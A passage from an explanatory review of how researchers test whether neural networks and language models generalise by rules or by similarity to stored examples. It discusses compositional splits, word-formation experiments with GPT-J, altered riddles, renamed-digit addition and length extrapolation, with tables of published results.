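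Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can represent the general solution using a number of units proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. For a large family of tasks, the general solution therefore needs far fewer units. The experiments suggest that training often finds this solution, but nobody has proved that it must.

The network failed when a module was absent or when the training tasks fell into unconnected groups. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but the network did worse when a few were rare. This matters for models trained on the web, where some words and objects are very rare. Redhardt and colleagues could control which modules the training tasks covered because they had designed the tasks, but nobody has a full list of the parts that make up real text and images.

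The number of combinations a model trains on matters, even when they make up the same share of all possible combinations. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes simulated robots that learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. Robots trained on 60 of the 180 commands possible with 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns carried out 85.1% of the new commands. Success fell to 29% when they trained on 16 of the 48 commands possible with 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. Video models also improve on new groups of objects when their training includes more groups.

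These results agree that ordinary networks can learn to combine parts without special machinery if they see many different combinations. Repeating the same combinations helps little. Anyone reporting a test should therefore state how many different combinations the model saw, because a failure after 16 is much weaker evidence of a learner's limits than a failure after 16,000.

### Combinations leaked through pretraining

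These tests assume that the withheld combinations are new to the model. That was a safe assumption for the networks of 2017, which were trained only on SCAN. Xu and colleagues point out that a model's pretraining data may already have included the test combinations. Removing "blue circle" from the fine-tuning data doesn't make the combination new to the model if the phrase occurs thousands of times in the web text it was pretrained on.

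Invented words and symbols reduce the risk that a model learned the withheld combinations in pretraining, provided the operations are unfamiliar too. A model asked to reverse a string of Greek letters and then duplicate each symbol has probably seen code that does both. Researchers can check for this by running the model on the withheld combinations before fine-tuning. Ma and Anand's model could not do their tasks at all at that stage, so pretraining had not taught it the answers.

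Xu and colleagues propose a test that withholds no combinations. They show a model all the examples and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. In their task, a string of four letters determines a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four cells. Each also has two possible values, so there are 16 strings. A program that uses this structure needs only a short table of what each letter does, but a program can also reproduce the examples by storing all 16 grids. The researchers score the program from 0 to 100 by how much it shrinks the table and deduct points for errors.

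OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, but 0.7 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. Its programs for the scattered cells made hardly any mistakes, but they listed nearly every case individually. An ordinary accuracy test on those 16 strings would have given it almost full marks. The models in this comparison are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the method still works. Its weakness is that a model answering directly may not follow the rule it wrote down, or may follow one it cannot write down.

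### Splits that also change length

New combinations are often longer than familiar ones, so a model may fail on them because of the length or because of the combination. Lake and Baroni also ran a version of SCAN in which the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right. Many of these commands were also new combinations, since no training command joined an "around" phrase with "twice" to an "opposite" phrase with "thrice".

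They partly separated the two causes by giving the network the correct length of each answer. Its accuracy rose to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explains many of the errors but not all of them. Keeping test and training lengths equal from the start is simpler. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the five-step chains were no longer than those in training, so they can count as a test of combination. The model that had seen duplication only by itself got 66.7% of the nine-step chains right, but because these were longer than the training chains, we can't tell how much the new combination contributed to its errors.

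### When a rule is the wrong thing to want

These tests reward a model for assuming that parts keep their meaning wherever they appear. That assumption often fails in real data. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* gives the example of a student who knows Italian and is learning Spanish. The student can carry over much of the Italian vocabulary, but "cane", the Italian for dog, is "perro" in Spanish. The assumption also fails for idioms and for medicines that are safe separately but dangerous together.

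Where exceptions like these are common, a learner may need to remember individual examples, so a high exemplar propensity can be an advantage. The right aim depends on how the model will be used. A program that carries out written commands should treat a new verb like the ones it already knows. A translation program should do this too, but also keep the exceptions it has learned.

A withheld exception is not a fair test of either kind of learner. Nobody could work out "perro" from the rest of the vocabulary, so a model that answers "cane" has made the best guess available. The tester should withhold only combinations that follow the rule, leave the exceptions in training, and check that the model still gets the exceptions right. A model that passes on the new combinations but now gives "cane" as the Spanish word for "dog" is applying the rule to an exception.

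## Finding cases where a rule and a similar example give different answers

A tester who cannot retrain a model can still choose what to ask it. The useful questions are those for which a rule and the most similar known case give different answers, but for most questions the two give the same answer. English adjectives ending in -able, for example, nearly always form nouns with -ity, as "available" gives "availability". Someone who knows this rule will turn the invented adjective "tegornable" into "tegornability", and so will someone who knows no rule and copies similar words, because the nouns formed from similar adjectives nearly all end in -ability. Even a thousand correct answers to questions of this kind would not show the tester which method the model uses.

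To get different answers from the rule and the similar example, the tester can look for a part of the language where similar words behave differently, or change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong.

### The English past tense

The use of irregular words goes back to a long argument about English verbs. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network on pairs of verbs and their past tenses. They gave it no rule, but it correctly added -ed to many verbs it had not seen. Partway through training, it also made childlike errors such as "comed". Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing any explicit statement of that rule.

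Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network could make bad errors on new verbs, such as producing "membled" as the past tense of "mail". They proposed that people have two mechanisms, a rule that adds -ed to any verb and a memory for irregular verbs in which similar words reinforce one another. Pinker and Sandeep Prasada later tested this idea with invented verbs. People accepted "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which sounds like "cling" and "string", but they liked irregular forms less when the invented verb was less similar to real irregular verbs. Their ratings of regular forms did not depend on similarity to real regular verbs in the same way.

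Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes disputed this last finding in 2003. They found that people rated the regular past tense of an invented verb higher when real verbs with the same ending are reliably regular, as all English verbs ending in an f sound are. One rule for all verbs cannot explain that, but similarity can, and so can a large set of narrower rules, some more reliable than others. Albright and Hayes wrote a program for each of these two accounts, fitted both to the same list of real verbs and found that the narrower rules predicted people's ratings better.

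### Two rival models of the same training data

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, applied this method to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They chose it because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. They studied how adjectives become nouns. Adjectives in -able and -ish are regular, usually taking -ity and -ness respectively. Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either ending. In the Pile, 4,508 different nouns formed from -ive adjectives end in -ity and 2,438 in -ness. Of those formed from -ous adjectives, 1,372 end in -ity and 2,450 in -ness.

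The researchers fitted two simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile and checked which better predicted GPT-J's choices on new words. One of them, Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner, uses rules. It compares pairs such as "active, activity" and "sensitive, sensitivity" and forms a rule from what they have in common, such as "add -ity to adjectives ending in -tive". It then merges narrow rules into broader ones. Each rule's confidence score is the share of matching words that the rule gets right. The score can also penalise rules that few words support, so a rule that is right for three words out of three may rank below one that is right for 95 out of 100. For a new word, the model applies the matching rule with the highest score.

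The Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky introduced in the 1980s, has no rules. It stores every word, measures how similar the new word is to each of them, and adds up the similarities separately for -ity and -ness. The ending with the larger total wins. In a common form of the model, the total for an ending is

S = Σ nⱼ · e^(−dⱼ/s),

where the sum covers every stored word j that takes that ending. The distance dⱼ measures how much the new word differs from word j, and s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The weight nⱼ depends on the version of the model. In the type-based version every word counts once, so nⱼ is 1. In the token-based version nⱼ is the number of times the noun occurs in the training text.

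The choice of version can reverse the answer. Suppose a new adjective has one stored neighbour with -ness at distance 1 and three with -ity at distance 2, and that s is 1. If each word counts once, -ness gets e^(−1), or 0.37, and -ity gets 3 × e^(−2), or 0.41, so -ity narrowly wins. If every occurrence counts, and the -ness noun occurs 1,000 times in the training text and each -ity noun 200 times, the totals are 368 and 81, so -ness wins. Hofmann and colleagues also fitted the rule model both ways.

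### GPT-J's choices on invented adjectives

They generated 50 invented adjectives for each ending and checked that neither the adjectives nor the two possible nouns for each appeared in the Pile. They took the noun with the higher probability as GPT-J's answer and averaged the results over 12 prompts. The table shows how often each model's answer matched GPT-J's.

| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Similarity, types | Similarity, tokens |
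|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

For the regular endings, all four versions always predicted the usual noun, so they matched GPT-J equally often. For the variable endings, the token-based similarity model matched GPT-J best. For -ous, it was better than each of the other three versions by a statistically significant margin, but for -ive, the token-based rule model was not significantly worse.

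The rule models and one of the similarity models predict different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The most reliable matching rule adds -ity after -tive, so both rule models predict "pepulativity". The type-based similarity model does too, because most of the nearby words take -ity. Of the nouns formed from adjectives ending in -lative, 88 end in -ity and 27 in -ness. But some of the closest words have very common nouns in -ness. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" 26 times. The token-based similarity model therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

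Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples and not by rule, but the match rates alone are fairly weak evidence for this. With 50 words per ending, the difference between 0.703 and 0.657 is about two words, and the difference between 0.688 and 0.662 is about one. The rule and similarity models agreed on 54% of the -ive and -ous words. If that figure applies to the two token-based versions, they disagreed on 46 words, and GPT-J matched the similarity model on about 26 of them and the rule model on about 20. Even the best model failed to predict about 30% of GPT-J's choices, where tossing a coin would miss 50%. The comparison shows that one particular similarity model comes closer to GPT-J than one particular rule model, so GPT-J could still be using a mechanism unlike either.

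### Testing a mixture of rules and memory

GPT-J might use a rule for the regular endings and similarity for the variable ones, as Pinker and Prince proposed for people. Invented words cannot show whether it does, because both methods give the same answer for "tegornable". Hofmann and colleagues therefore used real words to test whether GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones. If GPT-J forms regular nouns by rule, the frequency of a regular noun should not affect its confidence, because a rule builds the noun from scratch each time.

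They took adjectives for which only one of the two possible nouns, ending in -ity or -ness, occurs in the Pile, and measured confidence as the difference in log probability between that noun and the missing one. For ten adjective endings, they then compared nouns that occur at most ten times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns for every ending and every prompt, including the most regular endings, such as -ish and -less. The effect grew with the competition between -ity and -ness, which accounted for about 75% of the variation in its size. A similarity account predicts this pattern, since similar words should influence a well-remembered word less than a rare one.

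The result rules out a strict version of the mixed account, in which the model never stores regular nouns, but not a looser version, in which it stores them and also has a rule for new ones. Training teaches a language model to predict every word in its data, so we would expect it to become more confident about common nouns whether or not it had such a rule. Two errors give more direct evidence about new words. With one of the 12 prompts, GPT-J chose "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although no noun ending in -ishity occurs in the Pile. A rule that looked only at -ish would never produce these. But they are two choices out of 600, so GPT-J behaved almost exactly as such a rule would.

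### Whether people choose the same words

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The type-based similarity model matched the majority choice most often, for 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous adjectives. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 for 44% and 40%. The researchers attribute this to people counting how many different words follow a pattern, whereas language models are influenced by how often each word occurs. GPT-4's choices were also closest to those of the token-based similarity model.

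For these endings, though, the speakers agreed too little to give a model a clear answer to match. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, compared with 0.90 for -ish. After -ous, thirteen of them mostly chose -ity and nine mostly chose -ness. A model that disagrees with such narrow majorities may differ from people no more than people differ from one another.

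A second comparison avoids this problem. People rate a rare word such as "precancellation" as fairly familiar because they recognise its parts. Among 2,835 rare English words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar on average than the rest, but GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities. This fits the idea that GPT-J's knowledge depends on whole words and their frequencies.

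Nearly all the study's evidence concerns GPT-J, an old and fairly small model, although the University of Oxford's news release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, presents the study as a finding about ChatGPT. GPT-4's choices were even less like people's than GPT-J's were.

### Newer tests with invented words

More recent studies have tested other models with invented words, but they used different tasks, so they do not repeat the GPT-J experiment. The strongest evidence for something like a rule comes from *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which studied the choice between "a" and "an". The researchers gave three models an invented word as a single new symbol, with no letters to read. They built the symbol's internal vector to resemble those of real words, then changed it only along the direction that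 separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. This change strongly shifted which article the models chose when translating a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...".

Since everything else about the word stayed the same, the choice evidently depends on the one relevant feature, the first sound, as it would under a rule. The models cannot have memorised the article for an invented word. But "a" and "an" are almost perfectly regular, so a similarity model that gave most of its weight to the first sound would behave the same way. The experiment puts the models near the rule end of the scale of features used, but does not show that they always apply the rule.

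Other results are less favourable. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained models on Spanish verbs, some of which change their stem in certain forms, as in "pongo" and "ponga", and tested them on invented verbs that 107 native speakers had completed in an earlier experiment. The models learned the irregular pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to the invented verbs as the speakers had. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) tested models on both trained and new nouns to separate recall from generalisation. The models could recall the features of a trained noun but had not formed the broader expectation that would help with a new one.

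*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested language models on invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Accuracy followed the size of the language community more closely than the complexity of the grammar. A model that relies on stored examples should do better in a language with more text, but so should one that needs many examples to find a rule. The result therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

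Few developers publish their training data, which limits the use of Hofmann and colleagues' method on current models. A tester can get round this by putting a whole artificial language in the prompt. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and o3-mini, using nine invented nouns. Some took the regular plural ending -ka and others took irregular endings. The models then had to form plurals for six new nouns. Because the tester controls both how many nouns take each ending (types) and how often each noun appears (tokens), the design can also separate the effects of the two.

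### Changing a familiar problem

A second approach takes a task whose usual answer the model probably remembers and changes the task's conventions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) popularised this approach with tasks such as adding in base 9 and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, so a model that answers 89 has probably used ordinary base-10 addition. The sum 23 + 14 would be useless as a test because the answer is 37 in both bases. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse under the altered conventions, though they did not fail completely. The researchers also asked easier questions to check that a model had understood the new convention, because a misunderstanding could also cause errors.

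*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by researchers at Apple, changed the names and numbers in school word problems and sometimes added an irrelevant remark. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Scores fell with both kinds of change. A tester who changes the numbers has to keep the arithmetic equally easy, or the drop may come from harder sums. Both papers describe models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores should not be quoted as limits on current models.

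In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days. They gave both versions of every riddle to nine models, ten times each, and gave 100 people six items each.

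To test whether the models had memorised the original riddles, the researchers later showed each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The table lists five of the models, with the share of riddles each completed almost exactly and its accuracy.

| Solver | Riddles recalled almost exactly | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
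| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| All nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered versions easier, as expected of questions without a trick, but all nine models did worse on them. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of answering correctly rose by 43% on the original and fell by 24% on the altered version. This is the study's best evidence that memory was causing errors, because a model that was simply bad at riddles would have done worse on both.

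A model that recalls a riddle can still answer correctly when the riddle is altered so that the original answer no longer applies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same share of the riddles, but Gemini got 86% of the altered ones right and Claude got 35%.

These figures probably understate what the models could do. None of them ran in thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Newer models have also come out since. Some of the altered riddles are also odd. The obvious answer to "I have branches, fruit, a trunk, and leaves. What am I?" is "a tree", but someone who hears a question in that form may reasonably expect a catch. Fascendini and colleagues reply to this objection that, even if expecting a trick is sensible, the models are still responding to the form of the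 question rather than to what it requires. That seems right for the cowboy question, which contains everything needed to see that there is no puzzle.

### Renaming the symbols

Renaming the symbols in a problem keeps the rule but removes the familiar wording. When Hu and colleagues did this with base-9 sums, the model may have failed only because it lacked information about what the letters stood for. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*. They replaced the ten digits with letters, so that 7 might become Y, and put the complete addition table for the new symbols in the prompt, testing numbers of up to 20 digits.

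Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of the sums right with ordinary digits and 7.5% with letters. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 9.6%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.9% to 16.1%. In their summary, Yan and colleagues give 7.5% as the upper limit for accuracy with letters, but their results include higher figures, such as 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode. They conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule.

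The drop is real, but it does not show what the models were doing instead, because a long sum requires a correct step in every column and even small error rates build up quickly. A model that followed the right procedure but got each column right only 80% of the time would solve about 7% of sums with 12 columns. Short sums are therefore a better test of the rule. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) renamed the digits in sums of three to five digits. When the new symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o still got 94% right, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got them all right.

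The two tests differ in more than length. De Leeuw and colleagues gave the models a dictionary from digits to symbols and accepted answers in either form. A model could therefore translate the sum into digits, add in the usual way and leave the answer in digits. This procedure is legitimate, and it is enough for anyone who only needs correct answers to sums in a new notation, but it does not show that the model can add without relying on the familiar digits.

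Yan and colleagues tested that point more directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on ordinary sums. Its accuracy on ordinary sums rose from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy on renamed sums fell from 0.6% to zero. If the training had improved a general procedure for adding, some of the benefit should have carried over to the renamed sums. Training on sums written with letters raised accuracy on those sums to 31%, but the model then got none of the ordinary sums right.

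Models that write out long chains of reasoning did much better. A second language model judged whether each solution had added the digits in every position correctly. With letters, Llama 3.3 70B did this in 0.8% of cases, while a version of Llama 70B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 did it in 43%. With ordinary digits, the reasoning version did slightly worse, at 69% against 74%. So most of the ordinary model's drop with letters came from how it tackled the problem, not from a fixed inability to handle new symbols.

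Yan and colleagues also swapped the order of the numbers. A model that has learned the rule for addition should give the same answer to A + B and B + A, whereas one that relies on memorised sums might have memorised only one of them. Qwen2.5-7B got the first order right and the second wrong in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or about 15%. But it was right on only 83% of sums overall, so we would expect this mismatch in 0.83 × 0.17, or 14%, of pairs if its errors on the two orders were unrelated. The count therefore adds little to the accuracy figure, and it cannot distinguish reliance on memorised sums from occasional errors in applying the rule.

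### Where the wrong answers fall

A model may score lower on altered problems because it is recalling answers to the originals or because it applies a rule unreliably. If its wrong answers are often the answers to the original problems, it was probably recalling them, but scattered wrong answers could come from mistakes in carrying out the right procedure.

De Leeuw and colleagues designed their renamed sums to show this. In some, the new symbols were ordinary words that formed a question. With "what" for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign and so on, the sum 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". A model that answers "Paris" has responded to the familiar question, but even a wrong number shows that it tried to add. The table shows the results from 50 attempts with each kind of symbol.

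| Model | Correct, meaningless strings | Correct, unrelated words | Correct, words forming a short question | Answered the question instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 6% |

(The study also tested DeepSeek r1, but its published accuracy is identical to GPT-4o's for every kind of symbol except the meaningless strings, which suggests a copying error.)

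GPT-4o always tried to add and never answered "Paris", but the meaning of the words somehow disrupted the calculation, so its errors were wrong sums. All of o1's errors, by contrast, were answers to the question. An accuracy score alone would not have revealed this difference. Two of the models in the table still got about nine sums in ten right with the most misleading symbols, so De Leeuw and colleagues go too far in taking their results as evidence that language models have no genuine reasoning ability.

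In the riddle study, 90.8% of the models' errors on altered versions involved looking for a trick that was no longer there. This figure includes two kinds of error. A model may recall the answer to the original riddle, such as the horse's name, or it may misapply a general habit and invent a new trick because riddles usually have one. A tester can separate the two by counting how many wrong answers match the original solution.

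People also make both kinds of mistake. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. People are also slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names another colour, which resembles the disruption in GPT-4o's sums. So a solver that wrongly gives a remembered answer did not use the rule on that occasion, but it may still have learned the rule.

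The riddle study did not compare people and models on equal terms. Fascendini and colleagues excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, which makes sense for measuring how well people solve riddles. But the models had often memorised the original riddles and could wrongly repeat the remembered answers, a mistake that people who had never heard the originals could not make. A fairer comparison would give the altered versions to people who know the originals well and count how many still give the original answer, such as that the horse is called Friday.

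## Testing beyond the trained range and length

A tester who can generate cases freely can raise one property, such as the size of a shape or the number of digits in a sum, step by step past the largest value in training. A network that has learned no rule will still give answers outside the trained range, and occasionally they will be right. The tester therefore needs to know how networks behave there by default before treating correct answers, even far outside the range, as strong evidence of a rule.

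### What networks do by default outside their range

Many networks consist of simple units that add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU. The line-drawer from the squares example is a network of four of them. If r(z) stands for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, its answer is

r(x) + 2r(x − 1) + 3r(x − 2) + 3r(x − 4).

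This formula fits all five training points. Past x = 4, every unit is active, so the output rises by 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 for each further step in x.

Along a straight path, a ReLU network's output becomes linear once the input has passed the last point where a unit switches on or off. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in trained networks this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also proved that the slope settles to a constant, but only for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width. In experiments, networks of other depths and widths behaved the same way.

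These networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well when the training data covered every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input had stayed constant in training, as in the braking example, where the road was always dry.

Networks with other units extrapolate differently. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. A two-layer network of this type might well answer 100 at x = 10, as the squarer does, but much of that success would be due to the choice of units.

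The same explanation covers some more impressive successes, such as graph networks that can find the lengths of shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training. Each step of the standard method adds the length of each edge to the distance already covered and takes the smallest total. Taking a minimum is not linear, so an ordinary network learns it only approximately, and only within the training range. If the designer builds the minimum into the architecture, the network has to learn only the addition, which it extrapolates well. Xu and colleagues conclude that success depends on building in the non-linear parts of the task, which requires the designer to know what they are. A useful control is to train the same architecture on a second task with a different shape outside the training range. If it extrapolates well on only one of the two, the match between architecture and task probably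 explains the success.

The default looks different for photographs, which have thousands of input values. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Katie Kang (not the Kang of the video experiments), Setlur and colleagues (2023) found, on eight datasets of images and text, that predictions tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. This is the average training answer for a network that predicts a number and learns from squared errors, and the overall frequency of each label for a classifier.

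They trace it to the later layers, which respond strongly only to a narrow set of patterns. An unfamiliar image contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. Most of the output then comes from the biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds whatever the input.

In one experiment, a network trained to predict rewards could name the object in a photograph, earning 1 if right and losing 4 if wrong, or decline and earn nothing. With ten equally common classes, guessing blindly earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. The network declined more often as the researchers added noise to the photographs. The refusals alone don't show that it had learned to recognise unfamiliar images, because declining is also what the best constant policy would do.

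The drift has exceptions. It did not occur for images altered to fool the network. A network that estimated people's ages gave higher ages for faces with speckled noise, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

The two defaults are compatible because inputs can become unfamiliar in different ways. A speed or a weight can keep increasing, and the straight-line result applies to that case. A pixel can't get brighter than white, so a photograph becomes unfamiliar when its pattern changes, and the network may hardly respond to the new pattern. We can't infer much from either result about a language model writing out a long sum, where the input is a longer row of familiar symbols.

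A network that drifts towards a constant answer can also score well by luck. If most of the training reviews were positive, and 90% of the reviews in an unfamiliar test set are too, a network that ignores the text and always answers "positive" scores 90%. It helps to report what the best constant answer and a straight-line extension would have scored on the same test.

### Visual analogies at increasing distance

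Testing a model at several distances outside its trained range shows how quickly it fails as the distance grows, which a single test can't show. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge, which therefore has test regions at increasing distances. Its images show green squares that have 42 levels each of brightness, size and position. A typical problem is "size 2 is to size 4 as size 3 is to what?", and the network picks the answer from seven images. The networks trained on region 1, which contains small, dim squares in the upper left. Regions 2 to 6 contain squares that are steadily larger, brighter and closer to the lower right.

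| Network | Region 1 (trained) | Region 2 | Region 4 | Region 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 94.8% | 23.9% | 19.1% | 16.7% |
| With context normalisation | 99.1% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 61.6% |

Guessing gives 14%, so the ordinary network, which had learned to solve the analogies for familiar squares, lost nearly all of that ability at the first step outside the trained region.

Context normalisation takes each of the network's internal features, subtracts its average over the four images in the problem, and divides by its spread over the same images. If a feature simply measured size, subtraction would turn both the sizes 2, 4, 3 and 5 and the sizes 37, 39, 38 and 40, from region 6, into −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The problem from region 6 would then be the same as one the network had already been trained on. Dividing by the spread does the same for problems in which every difference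 is twice as large.

The designers knew that only differences matter in this task and built that knowledge into the network. The result is still informative, because the normalisation acts on features the network has to learn, and those features need not track size evenly beyond the trained region. Accuracy of 61.6% suggests that they tracked it only roughly. When the researchers normalised over groups of five images, which mixed neighbouring problems together, accuracy in region 6 was 31.6%, so the benefit depended on matching the structure of the task. The networks with normalisation apply something like a general relation, but training on the analogies alone did not produce it.

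### Longer sums

Researchers usually test language models beyond the trained range by giving them longer problems, most often in addition. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, explain that addition is suitable because it uses only a few symbols, a finite set of rules determines every answer without exception, and a short algorithm can apply those rules. By their definition, a model trained on numbers of up to N digits is extrapolating when it adds numbers of N + 1 digits or more.

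Longer sums also need no new facts, since the 200 basic sums of column addition are enough for any length. And nobody can memorise the answers, because there are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of 12-digit numbers.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical protocol. The models train on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right and the model stops in the right place.

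Longer numbers require more steps, and they also put the digits that must be added together further apart in the text. A transformer receives each digit with a code for its place in the text, and to add the hundreds it has to find the third digit from the end of each number. A model could have learned to add and carry but still pair the wrong digits when the numbers are longer.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on sums of up to 20 digits. They also gave one version a column number for each digit.

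| Training | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| With column numbers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The column numbers prevented most of the collapse in accuracy at 21 digits, even though they contain no information about adding or carrying. Much of the collapse therefore came from a failure to line up the digits rather than from a missing rule. Accuracy still declined with the column numbers, so alignment was not the only problem.

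Other aids include writing the answer from the units upwards, so that the model produces the digits in the order that carrying requires. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that such methods let transformers handle numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy.

Training on intermediate steps can make a larger difference. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only on final answers in arithmetic with remainders scored at or barely above chance in every setting when tested at twice the longest trained length. The models in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* learned from records of each step, on numbers of at most five digits. Their accuracy was perfect on sums up to the longest the researchers could test.

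Training models to use tools has produced similar results. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and an LSTM, two networks with fixed-size memory, to use an external tool with pointers into the text. After demonstrations with five-digit numbers, both added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A Mamba model trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by short numbers also remained highly accurate when the longer number had up to 1,000 digits.

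The likely reason is that a pointer makes every step look alike. Step 900 of a long sum involves two digits and a carry, as step 3 does, so the model repeats a familiar operation even when the sum is longer than any in training. This still counts as learning a procedure, because the model has to choose the steps and keep them in order. A model that sends the whole sum to a calculator will also get it right, but the tester learns only that it can recognise when to use one.

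### Training a model to follow the written rule

Hu and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting the rule itself, a short program for column addition, in each prompt. The model learned to quote each line of the program before following it, then write down the new values of the variables. In ordinary written solutions, a model has to work out from a line such as "7 + 6 + 0 = 3" that the 0 is the carry. In the new format, the quoted line identifies the two digits and the carry before the model adds them.

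"Case-Based or Rule-Based: How Do Transformers Do the Math?" tested whether models fine-tuned to add numbers of one to five digits could add longer ones. The training gave the models explicit rules for addition and taught them to recite and follow the rules step by step. Llama-2-7B then got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after training on worked steps without the rules. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95% on 12-digit sums.

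The models always chose the right line of the program, and their wrong answers came from carrying it out badly. For example, a model told to remove the last digit from a list occasionally removed two. The researchers compare these mistakes to those of people who copy a digit wrongly or forget to carry. An accuracy of 95% on 12 digits implies that the model handled about 99.6% of columns correctly, which is consistent with a model that has learned the procedure and makes occasional slips.

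The models were given the program, so this experiment does not show that they discovered the rule. GPT-3.5 was also not completely new to 12-digit sums, because the five-digit limit applied only to the further training. It had evidently learned something about long numbers in pretraining, since it got 46.2% of 15-digit sums right when answering directly.

### Longer routes on a map

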